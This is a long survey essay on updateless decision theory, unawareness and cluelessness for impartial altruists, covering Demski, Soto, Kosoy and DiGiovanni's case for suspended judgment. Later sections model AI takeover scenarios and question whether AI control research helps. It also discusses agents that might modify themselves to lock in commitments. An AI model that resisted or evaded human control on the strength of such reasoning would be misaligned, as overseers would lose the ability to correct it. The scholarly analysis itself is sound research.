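The essay ends with an imagined critic, who says that an agent must trust its own prior because that prior is its best description of reality. Demski asks which prior we should give a UDT agent if we knew exactly what people valued and could build the agent to pursue it. The critic proposes our own. But we don't know exactly what our own prior is, so the agent would have to learn it by studying us. If it considered two candidates for the human prior equally likely and stayed updateless about which was right, it might act on a compromise that was catastrophic according to the correct one. The critic agrees that the agent should learn which prior is correct. Demski then points out that we, too, are still working out which prior to endorse.

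Another commenter asked why ordinary UDT couldn't handle this, since an agent that is unsure what to value can adopt the policy of finding out and then acting accordingly, and that policy will look best from its prior. Demski replied with an example in which an AI system thinks it equally likely that people value rainbows and that they value puppies. It can fill the world with rainbows, worth 100 if people value rainbows, or with puppies, worth 90 if they value puppies. UDT does learn in this case, because the policy of finding out first is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth only 50.

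But suppose that under each hypothesis, people also care just as much about what the agent would have made had the other hypothesis been true. Making rainbows in both cases then scores 200 if people value rainbows and 0 if they value puppies, an average of 100. Finding out what people value before choosing still averages 95, so the agent makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Demski calls hypotheses like these "nosy neighbours" and argues that they are hard to exclude from a broad prior.

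Wei Dai doubted that UDT had a special problem. An ordinary Bayesian might also start with a high probability that a god who never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and would then avoid apples all its life. Dai argued that reasonable priors would give little weight to such gods or to lizards, and that deciding which priors are reasonable is a task for philosophy and has little to do with learning. Dai also thought it fine to keep paying Omega every week. Demski answered that an updateful agent can at least use evidence and feedback to correct a bad hypothesis, whereas UDT relies on the prior probability alone. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't help with Dai's example, because the god leaves no evidence before death. Another reader argued that for every world that rewards a given behaviour there may be one that punishes it. Demski granted that the essay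 had overstated how often lizards would matter, but did not expect everything to cancel out.

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on related problems, objected that an opponent might exploit any update, including one an agent makes to its prior on learning which beliefs it endorses. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, had already argued that learning and strategic commitment conflict. An agent that lets a piece of information affect its choices can use that information, but it gives some control over those choices to anyone who can predict or influence what it learns. On this view, open-mindedness is a judgement about which partial commitments are likely to be worth making, and it does not remove the conflict. Soto recommended studying particular environments and the priors people actually have instead of looking for a general solution. Demski hoped for a compromise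 in which the agent accepts some of Omega's offers and refuses the rest. Soto replied that the agent still has to choose, for each piece of information, whether to let it affect its choices.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Soto's starting point, arguing that an updateless agent should never fear information because it already has a policy for what to do on receiving it. This is a good answer for information the agent could foresee, but it does not cover Macé and colleagues' Alice, who has no policy for discovering crazy predictors because she had not conceived of them.

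Vanessa Kosoy agreed with Demski that an agent cannot learn and also judge everything from its original prior forever. She proposed that agents stay updateless about physical facts, such as how a coin landed, but learn about logical ones, such as the digits of π. Kosoy believed that a formal condition from her own theory implies something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it. Alice's discovery does not fit easily on either side of this division, because the existence of crazy predictors is a physical matter, but Alice only began to consider it, without observing or proving it.

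Awareness growth plays almost no part in Demski's argument, because the agent has the lizards in mind from the beginning and its list of possibilities doesn't grow. Demski takes from Macé and colleagues the idea that an updateless agent may replace its prior with one it endorses more, and gives it a new justification. One of the proposal's originators pointed out in the discussion that they had always intended two reasons for replacing a prior, becoming aware of new possibilities and reflecting on how to set priors. They developed the first and left the second for later work. Demski's defence is mostly about the second. An agent that thinks of a new principle for setting priors has become aware of something, but current unawareness theory deals with new states, acts and consequences, so it has little to offer such an agent.

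### Would an open-minded agent stay open-minded?

Demski's imagined critic also objected that an agent that sometimes updates can foresee that it will later act against its present wishes, so it has a reason to alter itself to be fully updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved UDT itself free of this problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch such proofs in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say that a property of an agent "tiles" if an agent with that property isn't motivated to change it.

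Their simplest result concerns a version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, so an agent's success depends on how it behaves and not on how it reaches its decisions. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then another that only pretends to modify the agent and afterwards does what the modified agent would have done. The two policies produce the same behavior and are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying, because an agent that chooses everything in one step never really has to trust its later decisions.

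They also prove a result for an earlier version of UDT, which chooses one action at a time. This agent need not know what it will do later, but it must know how it will decide, and it must know or overestimate how good its later choice will be. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move. The proof also assumes that the agent's separate decisions are coordinated, because otherwise the agent can get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice and asks again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red and may get only $5.

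All these proofs use one prior and one fixed set of observations and actions, so they do not cover an agent whose awareness grows. An open-minded agent may not tile. By her original prior, which includes only normal predictors, Alice gets 0 if she is certain to stand firm and −1 if anything could make her swerve. If she suspects that a new idea might change her mind, she has a reason to commit in advance to standing firm, which is the kind of hasty commitment that Macé and colleagues want to prevent. But she might instead leave herself free to change her mind because she expects her better-informed self to choose more wisely.

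Macé and colleagues discuss whether an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded, but they don't settle the question. They suggest that it would want to only for one of three reasons. Staying open-minded might take too much computation. It might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it does not currently endorse. Or others might respond better to a closed-minded agent, for instance because they find its policy easier to simulate. A full answer would need a model of what an agent expects to believe after a discovery that it can't yet describe.

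The last part of *Understanding Trust* comes closer to unawareness. Demski and colleagues ask how UDT should work for an agent that has not had time to think through the consequences of what it knows. They start from logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Such an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, so Demski and colleagues call its prior "terrible", and a commitment based on it would be arbitrary. The list of statements the agent has given probabilities to also grows over time, but it is always finite, and a statement that describes the agent's whole state of belief is always too long to be on it.

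Demski and colleagues treat this as ordinary updating, though it looks like awareness growth. They use an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat, which extends the agent's probabilities to the long statements so that each day's beliefs follow from the previous day's by conditionalisation. The proposal resembles de Canson's view that a fixed set of possibilities is enough, and it shares a weakness with that view. Eisenstat's conditions allow the agent to be certain that its beliefs will never change, in which case any change in its beliefs is an event to which it gave probability zero.

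Demski and colleagues also look for another way to limit the damage from a bad prior. In another version of the mugging, Omega's coin may be biased, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. Suppose Omega bases its decision to give the $100 only on what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses. The agent should then estimate the probability h of heads and pay if 10h is less than 100(1 − h), that is, if h is below 10/11. But if Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay regardless. So an agent with a fixed prior can still use evidence whenever it has no strategic reason to ignore it. Demski and colleagues hope to find conditions under which an agent that is still thinking would do the same. If they succeed, the agent would not need to replace its prior the way an open-minded agent does. None of the 16 works they cite is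 about unawareness, and they do not cite *Open-minded updatelessness*.

### Testing commitments in 2026

The most recent related work has moved from theories of ideal agents to tests of actual models. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes a research programme on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. The center published an agenda for this work in April and has since posted a short report on first tests of how willing AI models are to make commitments.

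Alice's problem is about what an agent does with a commitment after it thinks of something new, so willingness to commit is only part of what matters. Researchers could also have a model choose a bargaining policy, then mention a kind of counterpart it had not considered, and see whether it changes the policy. They could vary whether the suggestion comes from the counterpart or from someone with no stake in the outcome, to tell whether the model behaves more like the ex-ante optimal Alice or the unexploitable one.

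## From unawareness to suspended judgment about the best action

Alice can reconsider her plan because the predictor's move has shown her what she was missing, but people who want to do as much good as possible over the long run have to choose before they learn what they are missing. Joe Roussos raised this problem in *Unawareness for Longtermists*, a June 2021 talk at the Global Priorities Institute's *7th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*. Longtermism is the view that people with this aim should focus on the very long-run future, because so many beings may live in it.

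Philosophers had already argued that such people face cluelessness, meaning they have no adequate grounds for judging which of two actions has better overall consequences. In a typical case that Hilary Greaves described in 2016, we have some reasons to expect that the unforeseeable consequences of one action will be better, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. In 2020 Andreas Mogensen argued that our beliefs about the far future should be so imprecise that we can't tell whether giving to a malaria charity does more good than harm. Roussos added in slides that even someone who could weigh every known consideration would probably be unaware of the most important long-run effects. Roussos saw less of a problem for narrower aims, such as helping a particular population in the short term.

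Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, developed this worry into a full argument in a sequence of four posts. The third, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), contains the formal model. The argument is about impartial altruists, who give moral weight to everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time. They have not conceived of many of the consequences that matter to them. Their intuitive best guesses do not account for these consequences precisely, so their beliefs about these consequences should be imprecise. This imprecision is usually so great that they can't say which of two actions is better.

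DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruists should suspend judgment about which action is best, which is different from judging the actions equally good. They may still have other reasons to choose one action over another, such as honesty or care for their families.

### Consequences nobody has conceived of

DiGiovanni, following L. A. Paul and John Quiggin, distinguishes two kinds of unawareness. Awareness is coarse when a person thinks of a possibility only under a vague description, such as "humans settle other star systems", that covers worlds of very different value. It is restricted when a possibility has not occurred to the person at all. Roughly, coarse awareness means missing refinements, and restricted awareness means missing expansions.

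Unlike someone treating a headache, an impartial altruist cannot ignore most of what they are unaware of. Critics of longtermism use the term "determinative unawareness" for cases where the verdict on an action depends mainly on possibilities the agent is not aware of. For example, a donor might be deciding whether to support a campaign for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In the long run, the effect on temperatures may matter less than the effects on wars, ecosystems and later technologies, which might come about in ways the donor has never thought of.

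Greaves and MacAskill anticipated this problem in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages who try to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because the benefits of science have not occurred to them. We may be in a similar position. They reply first that overlooking a distinction is like lacking a piece of information. Either can change an action's expected value, but a choice can still be rational given the information and distinctions available to the agent. They also reply that the agent can add a catch-all to the list of possibilities and give it a probability and a utility.

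DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty we at least know what we are trading off. If B saves two more lives than A in one world, and A saves one more life than B in another world that is three times as likely, then A does better on average. An altruist's values apply to whole worlds, so a vague description of many worlds doesn't come with a number for this calculation. The catch-all also needs a number, and Greaves and MacAskill don't explain how to find one, as Roussos had already pointed out in slides.

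Greaves and MacAskill are right that a rational agent doesn't have to foresee everything. But in their first reply they assume that the agent already has an expected value to act on, which DiGiovanni disputes. DiGiovanni's contrast is also less sharp than it looks, because nobody specifies whole worlds in everyday decisions either. Steele and Stefánsson's tenant can sensibly assign a utility to "the rent rises" without describing the rest of history. So the disagreement is about when a description becomes too coarse to evaluate.

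### When a best guess is good enough

DiGiovanni accepts that we can trust our intuitions about eating a sandwich, because we understand how sandwiches affect people and have a long record of eating them safely. He thinks neither reason applies to the total consequences of an action, because the mechanisms are unfamiliar and nobody can check how an action affected the far future.

Gregory Lewis, a writer in the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good), replied that skilled forecasters beat chance on complicated political questions, often with quick guesses. DiGiovanni thinks this success is little evidence of how well altruists can judge their options, because forecasters predict fairly familiar kinds of events, while an altruist has to judge how much unfamiliar outcomes are worth and how far one action shifts their probabilities. Intuitions about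 this may reflect what a person finds interesting or hopes is true, so he thinks we can't assume they are even slightly better than chance.

He also points to cases in which a new consideration reversed people's view of an action. In an online question session in July 2026, *AMA*, a participant asked him for the clearest example. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to make people eat less beef, which look worse once campaigners realise that people may eat smaller animals instead, so that more animals suffer for the same amount of meat. The participant, who had known about this problem for years, replied that misjudging it would not be unawareness. In the participant's experience, effective altruists had updated on new evidence over the past decade but had found few really new hypotheses. DiGiovanni answered that people may have been only coarsely aware of such risks, without seeing the specific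 ways they could arise.

That answer makes his claim about past reversals easier to support but weakens the contrast between unawareness and uncertainty. If someone who knew of a risk and underestimated it counts as unaware, then many ordinary forecasting errors become evidence of unawareness. Another participant's example of alchemists fits the original claim better, because they discovered gunpowder while looking for eternal life and presumably had no idea of guns.

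Richard Ngo objected that we lack precise models in ordinary life too, so it is unclear why only the altruist should be clueless. The objection came up again when Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument for a competition. One entrant imagined a series of choices that starts with whether to press a button that would certainly end humanity. Later choices include stopping a group of bioengineers from releasing a deadly pandemic and persuading a government to take nuclear risks more seriously. If human extinction is bad, clearly nobody should press the button. The later cases are less clear, partly because a civilisation that survives one attack might become better at preventing the next. The entrant did not know at what point in the series we stop having justified preferences, and asked why that point should come before every choice that people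 actually face.

DiGiovanni's threshold is the point where the comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This gives a reason to treat sandwiches and the far future differently, but people will still disagree about which choices are arbitrary. An unclear boundary doesn't show that we are wrong about the clear cases on either side. But DiGiovanni's conclusion covers every pair of actions that people actually choose between, so a single convincing exception would refute it as stated.

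### Imprecise probabilities and UEV

With imprecise probabilities, a person's beliefs are a set of probability functions, written P, instead of a single one. A set can represent a situation where some considerations favour a high probability, others favour a low one, and the person has no principled way to balance them. In DiGiovanni's account, the evidence and the principles for interpreting it do not determine a single probability function, so P does not represent uncertainty about which of its members is correct.

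He uses such a set to define unawareness-inclusive expected value, or UEV. The agent lists the hypotheses it is aware of and adds a catch-all. For each one, the agent imagines some more specific versions, which DiGiovanni calls "fine-grainings", and gives each a value. These are rough stand-ins for worlds that the agent can't fully describe. For a strategy s, each probability function p in P then produces one expected value:

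EVₚ(s) = Σ p(w | s) v(w),

where w ranges over the fine-grainings and v(w) is the value of each. The UEV of s is the set of all these expected values.

In one of DiGiovanni's examples, the hypothesis is that a misaligned superintelligent AI takes over. The AI might turn everything it can reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans one per cent of it. One function in P gives these versions weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If we value the first version at 0 and the second at 10, the hypothesis is worth 2 under the first function and 8 under the second.

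Strategy A is better than B only if EVₚ(A) is greater than EVₚ(B) for every p in P. If neither strategy is better and they are not exactly equal under every p, they are incomparable. Suppose that A is better than B by 2 counting only the consequences we have conceived of, and that the unconceived part of the difference may lie anywhere from −10 to +8. The total difference then lies between −8 and +10, so A and B are incomparable. Adding a known benefit of 1 to A changes the range to −7 to +11, which still includes zero. If the two strategies had been exactly equal, any extra benefit would have made A better, but here A's known advantage would have to be more than 10.

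The strategies should be compared under each function separately. If B is worth x and A is worth x + 2, where x may lie anywhere from −10 to +8, the UEVs of the two strategies overlap almost completely, but A is better by 2 under every function. Incomparability therefore requires uncertainty about how the actions differ, not just uncertainty about a future they share.

Greaves and MacAskill thought that no plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for longtermism. They doubted, for instance, that a reasonable set of probability functions would include one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how often an intervention might backfire. Their example concerns how small the benefit might be, whereas DiGiovanni worries that the net effect might be negative.

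### The case for sharp probabilities

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational agents should have precise, or "sharp", probabilities. In his example, someone offers you two bets on a claim, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees you $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. But suppose your probability for the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Each bet looks good at some probabilities in that range and bad at others, so refusing it seems permissible, and you may end up refusing both.

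DiGiovanni's reply to a similar argument, about agents who can lose money through a series of trades, also applies to Elga's. When two options are incomparable, an agent is free to choose the one that avoids a bad sequence. If you refused the first bet, you can take the second without contradicting any of your preferences. The drawback is that your choice about the second bet may depend on what you did about the first, even though the second bet is the same either way. DiGiovanni finds this much easier to accept than an unsupported precise probability. Elga's argument may show that agents need to plan, but it doesn't determine which probability a clueless altruist should choose.

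DiGiovanni's main objection to precise probabilities is that choosing one over many others is arbitrary. A commenter on Tremlett and Aldred's announcement replied that every belief ultimately rests on something without further justification, and that probabilities need only be as precise as the decision requires. DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints of a range of probabilities are arbitrary too, because a person's principles are vague and any exact description of them will be somewhat arbitrary. But he thinks a range avoids the further arbitrariness of choosing one number inside it.

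The concession matters when a range only just includes zero. If A has a known advantage of 2, the actions are incomparable when the lower limit for the unconceived part is −2.1, but A is better when that limit is −1.9. DiGiovanni needs a range so wide that no reasonable choice of endpoints would change the result.

In *AMA*, someone posted a question on behalf of the AI model Claude about what qualifies a function to belong to P. It might be enough that the evidence doesn't rule the function out, or there might have to be a positive reason to take it seriously. DiGiovanni accepted neither standard exactly. He would start as if choosing precise probabilities and, whenever the choice between several functions seemed arbitrary, include them all. This procedure relies on the agent's sense of what is arbitrary, so people with the same evidence could end up with very different sets.

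### Whether the unknown effects cancel out

DiGiovanni has two main reasons for thinking the range is wide. One is that even an exhaustive list of categories leaves each one vague. His example is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that may be able to suffer. We could sort possible futures by how hard it is to detect suffering in such systems and by how much sympathy people have for them. But the number of categories grows exponentially as we add features, and within each category we would still have to weigh preventing cruelty against weakening human control of AI.

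His other reason is that the hypotheses we know of may be a biased sample. People who like to act may more readily think of ways their projects could succeed, while cautious people may think of ways they could fail. Interests, chance conversations and the habits of a community also affect which ideas occur to someone. The hypotheses in the catch-all could therefore be better or worse for the campaign than the ones we know, and it is unclear how much to adjust for this.

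William MacAskill and others have argued that unknown effects of this kind cancel out. On their view, if we have no idea whether an action's unforeseen effects are good or bad, we should count them as zero on average and decide by the effects we can estimate. In the example above, the unconceived part becomes 0, so A is better by 2.

DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new hypothesis would upset this balance. For example, a campaigner for digital minds might realise that public sympathy could help a hostile AI gain power. This should change the campaigner's view of the hypotheses still undiscovered, and the reasons for more pessimism about them are unlikely to exactly offset the reasons for more optimism.

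By itself, this doesn't show that the balance was wrong beforehand. A person can expect a discovery to change an estimate and still think a rise and a fall are equally likely. The Weak Reflection Principle that Pettigrew discusses allows this, as long as the possible changes average out. The commenter on the competition announcement made the related point that we can treat real unknowns as zero until we learn something, and update then. DiGiovanni has to answer that we already have reasons to expect a bias in each direction and no reason to think the biases balance. His argument therefore depends more on biased sampling than on what happens after a discovery.

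The question posted for Claude tested this with an example from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn contains coins with one black side and one grey side, and for every coin biased towards grey there is another equally biased towards black. Someone who draws a coin at random should give grey a probability of exactly ½, although they know almost nothing about that particular coin. DiGiovanni agrees. But the urn's contents are symmetric by construction, and he thinks we can have general reasons to doubt that unknown hypotheses are symmetric, even if we can't name any of those hypotheses.

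A follow-up question was whether those general reasons limit how wide the range can be. If the unknown effects are uneven because of biased sampling, the range should perhaps be no wider than the bias could plausibly make it. A large enough known advantage would then outweigh the unknown effects. The symmetry reply therefore fails as a general rule, but DiGiovanni still has to show in each case that the bias could outweigh the known advantage. He gives reasons to expect this when the whole future is at stake, but no way to measure it.

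### Learning from past surprises

An agent might estimate the bias from experience. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin laid the groundwork for this in a working paper, *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (2012). They model games in which players differ in what they are aware of. On the standard logical treatment of belief and awareness, a player cannot believe that there are propositions she is unaware of. Grant and Quiggin argue that she can still have inductive support for the idea, because she has overlooked things before and can see that other players overlook things she knows about. In the published version (2013), they also consider which rules of thumb suit decisions where players differ in awareness.

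Steele and Stefánsson endorse using such experience to value the catch-all. The agent finds a reference class of similar past decisions and looks at how their unforeseen consequences turned out. Suppose a government is considering a dam whose known benefits exceed its known costs by 2. If the overlooked effects of comparable dams had an average value of −3, the government's estimate falls to −1 and it should not build. Both pairs of writers discuss evidence that the unforeseen effects of new technologies have tended to be harmful. This approach improves on the symmetry reply because it lets the agent treat unknown effects as good or bad on balance when the record supports doing so.

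Longtermists lack a suitable reference class because nobody has seen how any past decision affected the whole of the future. Brian Tomasik, another writer on effective altruism, suggested looking at shorter periods. An altruist in 1800 could have done well by promoting peace, wisdom, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions, so these may still be good choices today.

DiGiovanni regards this as weak evidence, because what made those choices work on Earth for two centuries may have little to do with what determines value across the cosmos. The result also depends on the standard we use to judge the past. Philosophical reflection since 1800 may have been good for human welfare, but someone who wanted to save immortal souls would consider modern philosophy a disaster. In the worked example, weak evidence that shifted the range from [−8, +10] to [−7, +11] would not make the actions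 comparable.

In *AMA*, DiGiovanni was asked whether a good theory of the right reference class, such as movements that try to shape powerful technologies, would end cluelessness. He thought enough information and good enough reasoning could end it in principle, without anyone having to observe the far future. He doubted that success with forecasts a few years ahead would carry over, even if AI made those forecasts much better. He said sufficiently advanced AI might solve the problem, but it might not.

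DiGiovanni also relies on induction when he argues from past reversals that undiscovered considerations remain. He can do so and still reject Tomasik's suggestion, because past surprises can be evidence that more are likely without indicating which action they will favour. His argument is also close to Grant and Quiggin's original claim that experience supports a belief in one's own unawareness. Using experience to put a value on what is missing is a more demanding step, and it works best for repeated decisions with visible results, such as building dams.

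### The standard for a justified preference

In 2026 DiGiovanni separately stated a normative premise that the sequence had mostly taken for granted. As Tremlett and Aldred put it, an impartial preference for A over B is justified only if A has the higher "expected value". The phrase covers informal judgments as well as calculations. DiGiovanni said in *AMA* that another way of adding up all or most of the possible consequences would also meet this requirement.

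A competition entrant objected that this premise is unmotivated because being impartial need not mean considering every possible consequence. In one sense, judges are impartial when they are competent, diligent and free from bias. In another sense, a comparison is impartial if it doesn't matter which people receive the benefits. An altruist could meet either standard while considering only some consequences.

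A commenter replied that many altruists care about the overall effects of their actions, so other meanings of "impartial" do not help them. DiGiovanni similarly holds that it would be arbitrary to count some beings and leave out others when trying to make the world better. The entrant shows that altruists could adopt a less demanding aim, but doing so avoids DiGiovanni's problem by giving up the goal that caused it. Whether that is reasonable is a moral question that unawareness theory cannot settle.

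Other critics accepted imprecise probabilities but attacked the rule for comparing actions. *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (Aldred, 2026) describes the winning essay, which found a preference that DiGiovanni's own framework seems to justify.

| Action | Expected value under the first function | Expected value under the second |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 |
| B | −10 | 10 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
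| Toss a fair coin between A and B | 0 | 0 |

C is incomparable with A and with B, but neither function ranks it first. The coin toss is better than C under both functions, so an impartial altruist has a reason to prefer the toss. If people actually face such choices, the claim that impartial preferences are never justified is false. One judge called the argument "really neat" but doubted that we can identify actions like C in practice, or that altruists must prefer to randomise. The judge also thought that being best under a single function is weak support for an action that may look terrible under others. These objections limit the argument's practical importance but don't refute its logic.

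Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that the rule is too sensitive to outliers, since it makes A and B incomparable even if a thousand functions favour A and only one favours B. He proposed degrees of preference instead, measured for example by the difference between the midpoints of the two UEVs divided by the sum of their half-widths. In the earlier example, if B is worth exactly 0, A's UEV runs from −8 to +10. Its midpoint is 1 and its half-width is 9, so the preference for A is weak, at about 0.11.

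This uses more of the information in the range, but it makes the vague endpoints more important. If the unconceived part could be as low as −12 instead of −10, A's UEV would run from −10 to +10 and the preference for A would disappear. At −13, B would be preferred. One judge raised the same concern, that the boundaries are too fuzzy to support even a degree of preference. Aldred reported that the entries had not significantly changed the three judges' minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three, so this is weak evidence of how independent philosophers would assess the objections.

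### From revising beliefs to comparing actions

Most of the unawareness theory described so far, including reverse Bayesianism, is about what to believe after a discovery. DiGiovanni uses the same distinction between unawareness and uncertainty, and the same catch-all, to ask how to compare actions before the discovery. To compare them, the altruist needs to know how likely the unknown possibilities are and how good or bad they would be, which reverse Bayesianism does not specify.

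The role of the catch-all has also changed. The utility that Karni and Vierø give to "none of the above" only describes a patient's feelings about the unknown, so an economist could infer it from the patient's choices, and it needs no further justification. DiGiovanni's altruist wants to know what the unknown consequences are actually worth, and a number that only described the altruist's feelings would not help. The economists' representation theorems therefore do not supply the justification that Greaves and MacAskill's catch-all lacks.

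Economists have also combined unawareness with imprecise probabilities. *Ambiguity and awareness*, by Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin, models an agent that has a set of priors and updates each of them in the standard Bayesian way when it receives ordinary information. When the agent's awareness grows, it gains new states and the set of priors generally shrinks, so discoveries tend to make its beliefs more definite. DiGiovanni's altruist can't count on this, because a new consideration may settle one question but also reveal that the altruist's earlier ideas were a biased sample, which would leave the range for the remaining unknowns as wide as before or wider.

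## Choosing AI safety work under unawareness

Longtermists have an answer to cluelessness that applies especially well to AI. Most of an action's effects on the far future are unpredictable, but a few events, such as human extinction or an AI system taking and keeping control of the world, could permanently set the course of the future. Altruists who could change the chance of such a "lock-in" event would not need to foresee the next million years. Preventing an AI takeover is therefore one of the harder cases for DiGiovanni's argument, and he uses it as his main worked example.

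He asks whether work to prevent an AI takeover is better than doing nothing, judged by all its consequences. The answer affects which alignment work to do and whether the far future is a good reason to do any. It does not provide a method for aligning an AI system.

### Whether the goal is good and whether the work achieves it

DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of robustness, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention has outcome robustness if moving its target in the intended direction would make the world better overall. It has implementation robustness if it would move the target that way without side effects bad enough to outweigh the benefit. In both cases, "robust" means that the argument doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, such as considerations nobody has discovered yet.

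To judge whether preventing an AI takeover would be good, an impartial altruist has to compare whole futures. If humans stay in control, they may settle other star systems and spread their values there, as AI systems may do after a takeover. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear which would be better. Humans and AI systems could differ in how long they reflect before fixing their values permanently, how they approach philosophy and how well they cooperate. Some of the humans who might end up in charge are malevolent. If nobody from Earth settled space, alien civilisations might, with better or worse results.

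On implementation, his example is AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they have harmful goals. Control research might reduce the risk of a takeover, but it might also speed up AI development, make companies complacent about misaligned systems, or draw people away from work that would have reduced the risk more. It could also make a war with new weapons of mass destruction more likely, for instance by affecting the race between AI developers. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, give similar examples from other fields, drawing on work by Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research on dangerous pathogens could help someone build a weapon.

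### Six estimates for AI control

DiGiovanni puts these doubts into a small model with four kinds of future. In a "rogue" future, AI systems that have disempowered humans lock in their values and settle space. In a "benevolent" or "malevolent" one, humans of that kind do so. "Other" is a catch-all. Control work changes the probability of each kind, and its net effect is

Σ Δp(k) v(k),

where Δp(k) is the change in the probability of kind k and v(k) is the value of such a future. The four changes add up to zero, because any probability that leaves one kind goes to another.

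DiGiovanni then gives a range for each quantity. Control work might lower the probability of a rogue future by as much as 2 percentage points or raise it by as much as 1. A rogue future is worth between 0 and 1, and a benevolent one between 0.2 and 2. He says he made the numbers up, and that this is the point, since he sees no grounds for narrower ranges. Three pairs of estimates from these ranges give opposite verdicts.

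| Question | Estimate | Net effect of control work |
|---|---|---|
| How good is a benevolent future, if a rogue one is worth 0.7? | 2.0 | +0.0058 |
| | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| How does the work change the chance of a rogue future? | Lowers it by 0.5 points | +0.0005 |
| | Raises it by 0.5 points | −0.0045 |
| Where does the probability taken from rogue futures go? | All to benevolent futures | +0.0010 |
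| | One fifth to benevolent futures, the rest to "other" | −0.0003 |

In the first row, the work reduces the probability of rogue futures (worth 0.7) by 2 percentage points. One point goes to benevolent futures (worth 2), 0.9 to other futures (worth 0) and 0.1 to malevolent futures (worth −0.2). The net effect is −0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0058.

The sign changes when a benevolent future is worth 1.42, about twice the value of a rogue future, because only half of the probability taken from rogue futures goes to benevolent ones. The verdict therefore depends on implementation as well as on the value of the goal, although DiGiovanni presents this pair as a test of whether a benevolent future is better than a rogue one.

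Both signs occur within these ranges, but someone who finds the ranges too wide has no reason to accept the conclusion. DiGiovanni also assumes, for simplicity, that the values of the four kinds of future vary independently. This is questionable, because some unknowns would affect several of them together. For example, if it mattered very little whether anyone settles space, rogue and benevolent futures would both be worth less. Linking the values could narrow the range by excluding some of the more extreme pairings. But it would make no difference to the second pair, where only the effect on takeover risk changes.

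An intervention's value can also be uncertain because the value of the projects it displaces is uncertain. Suppose a safety campaign does 1 unit of good by itself but leads someone to drop a project that might be worth anything from −10 to +10. The campaign's total value then lies between −9 and +11, so it is no longer clearly better than nothing, even though the dropped project wasn't clearly better than nothing either.

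### Leaving the decision to better-informed successors

Altruists who can't tell which intervention would help might try to put their successors in a better position to choose. They could save money, do research, keep options open or recruit people who share their aims. Their successors will have thought of more possibilities, so leaving the large decisions to them seems sensible.

DiGiovanni replies that recruiting people and gaining influence over AI companies are large interventions with side effects. A movement that warns about powerful AI, for example, also draws attention to it. Saving money and doing research quietly have fewer side effects, but incomparability creates a problem even for them. Suppose an altruist who does no research will later take an action worth +10 under one probability function and −10 under another. Research would lead to a different action, worth +1 under both.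 Unlike the first action, the second is better than doing nothing under both functions, but it is not better than the first, because one function ranks the first higher. The altruist therefore has no impartial reason to do the research. DiGiovanni calls this example oversimplified and allows that some other principle might justify thinking more.

The example also depends on what the altruist would otherwise have done. Someone who would do nothing until they found a clearly good action has a reason to look for one, since +1 is better than 0 under both functions. DiGiovanni could then object only to the side effects of the research.

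### Learning by acting

A more ambitious version of this reply is that altruists should act now because acting is how they find out what they were missing. The most developed case for it comes from the Cluelessness Critiques Competition, which the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, held in summer 2026. Aldred and Tremlett report that it drew 76 essays and that Elliott Thornley won first prize. The call for entries, PhilEvents' *CFP*, had also offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or a truly original solution, but the judges did not award that money.

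dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, reports simulations of agents that face cluelessness. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, wrote the entire essay and its code. The forum user dan.pandori chose the line of critique from several that the model proposed, and reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, an agent has ten possible interventions with unknown values, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth exactly 0. It chooses 500 times. Whenever it tries an intervention, it receives a noisy measurement of that intervention's value. The essay compares four agents over 300 runs.

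| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Has one prior; draws a possible value for each intervention from its current beliefs and acts on the highest if it is above 0 | About 661 |
| Imprecise, picks freely | Has a set of priors; picks at random among the options that no other option clearly beats | About 670 |
| Imprecise, defaults to safety | Has the same set of priors; acts only if even the most pessimistic one favours acting | 0 |
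| Random | Picks any intervention | Near 0 |

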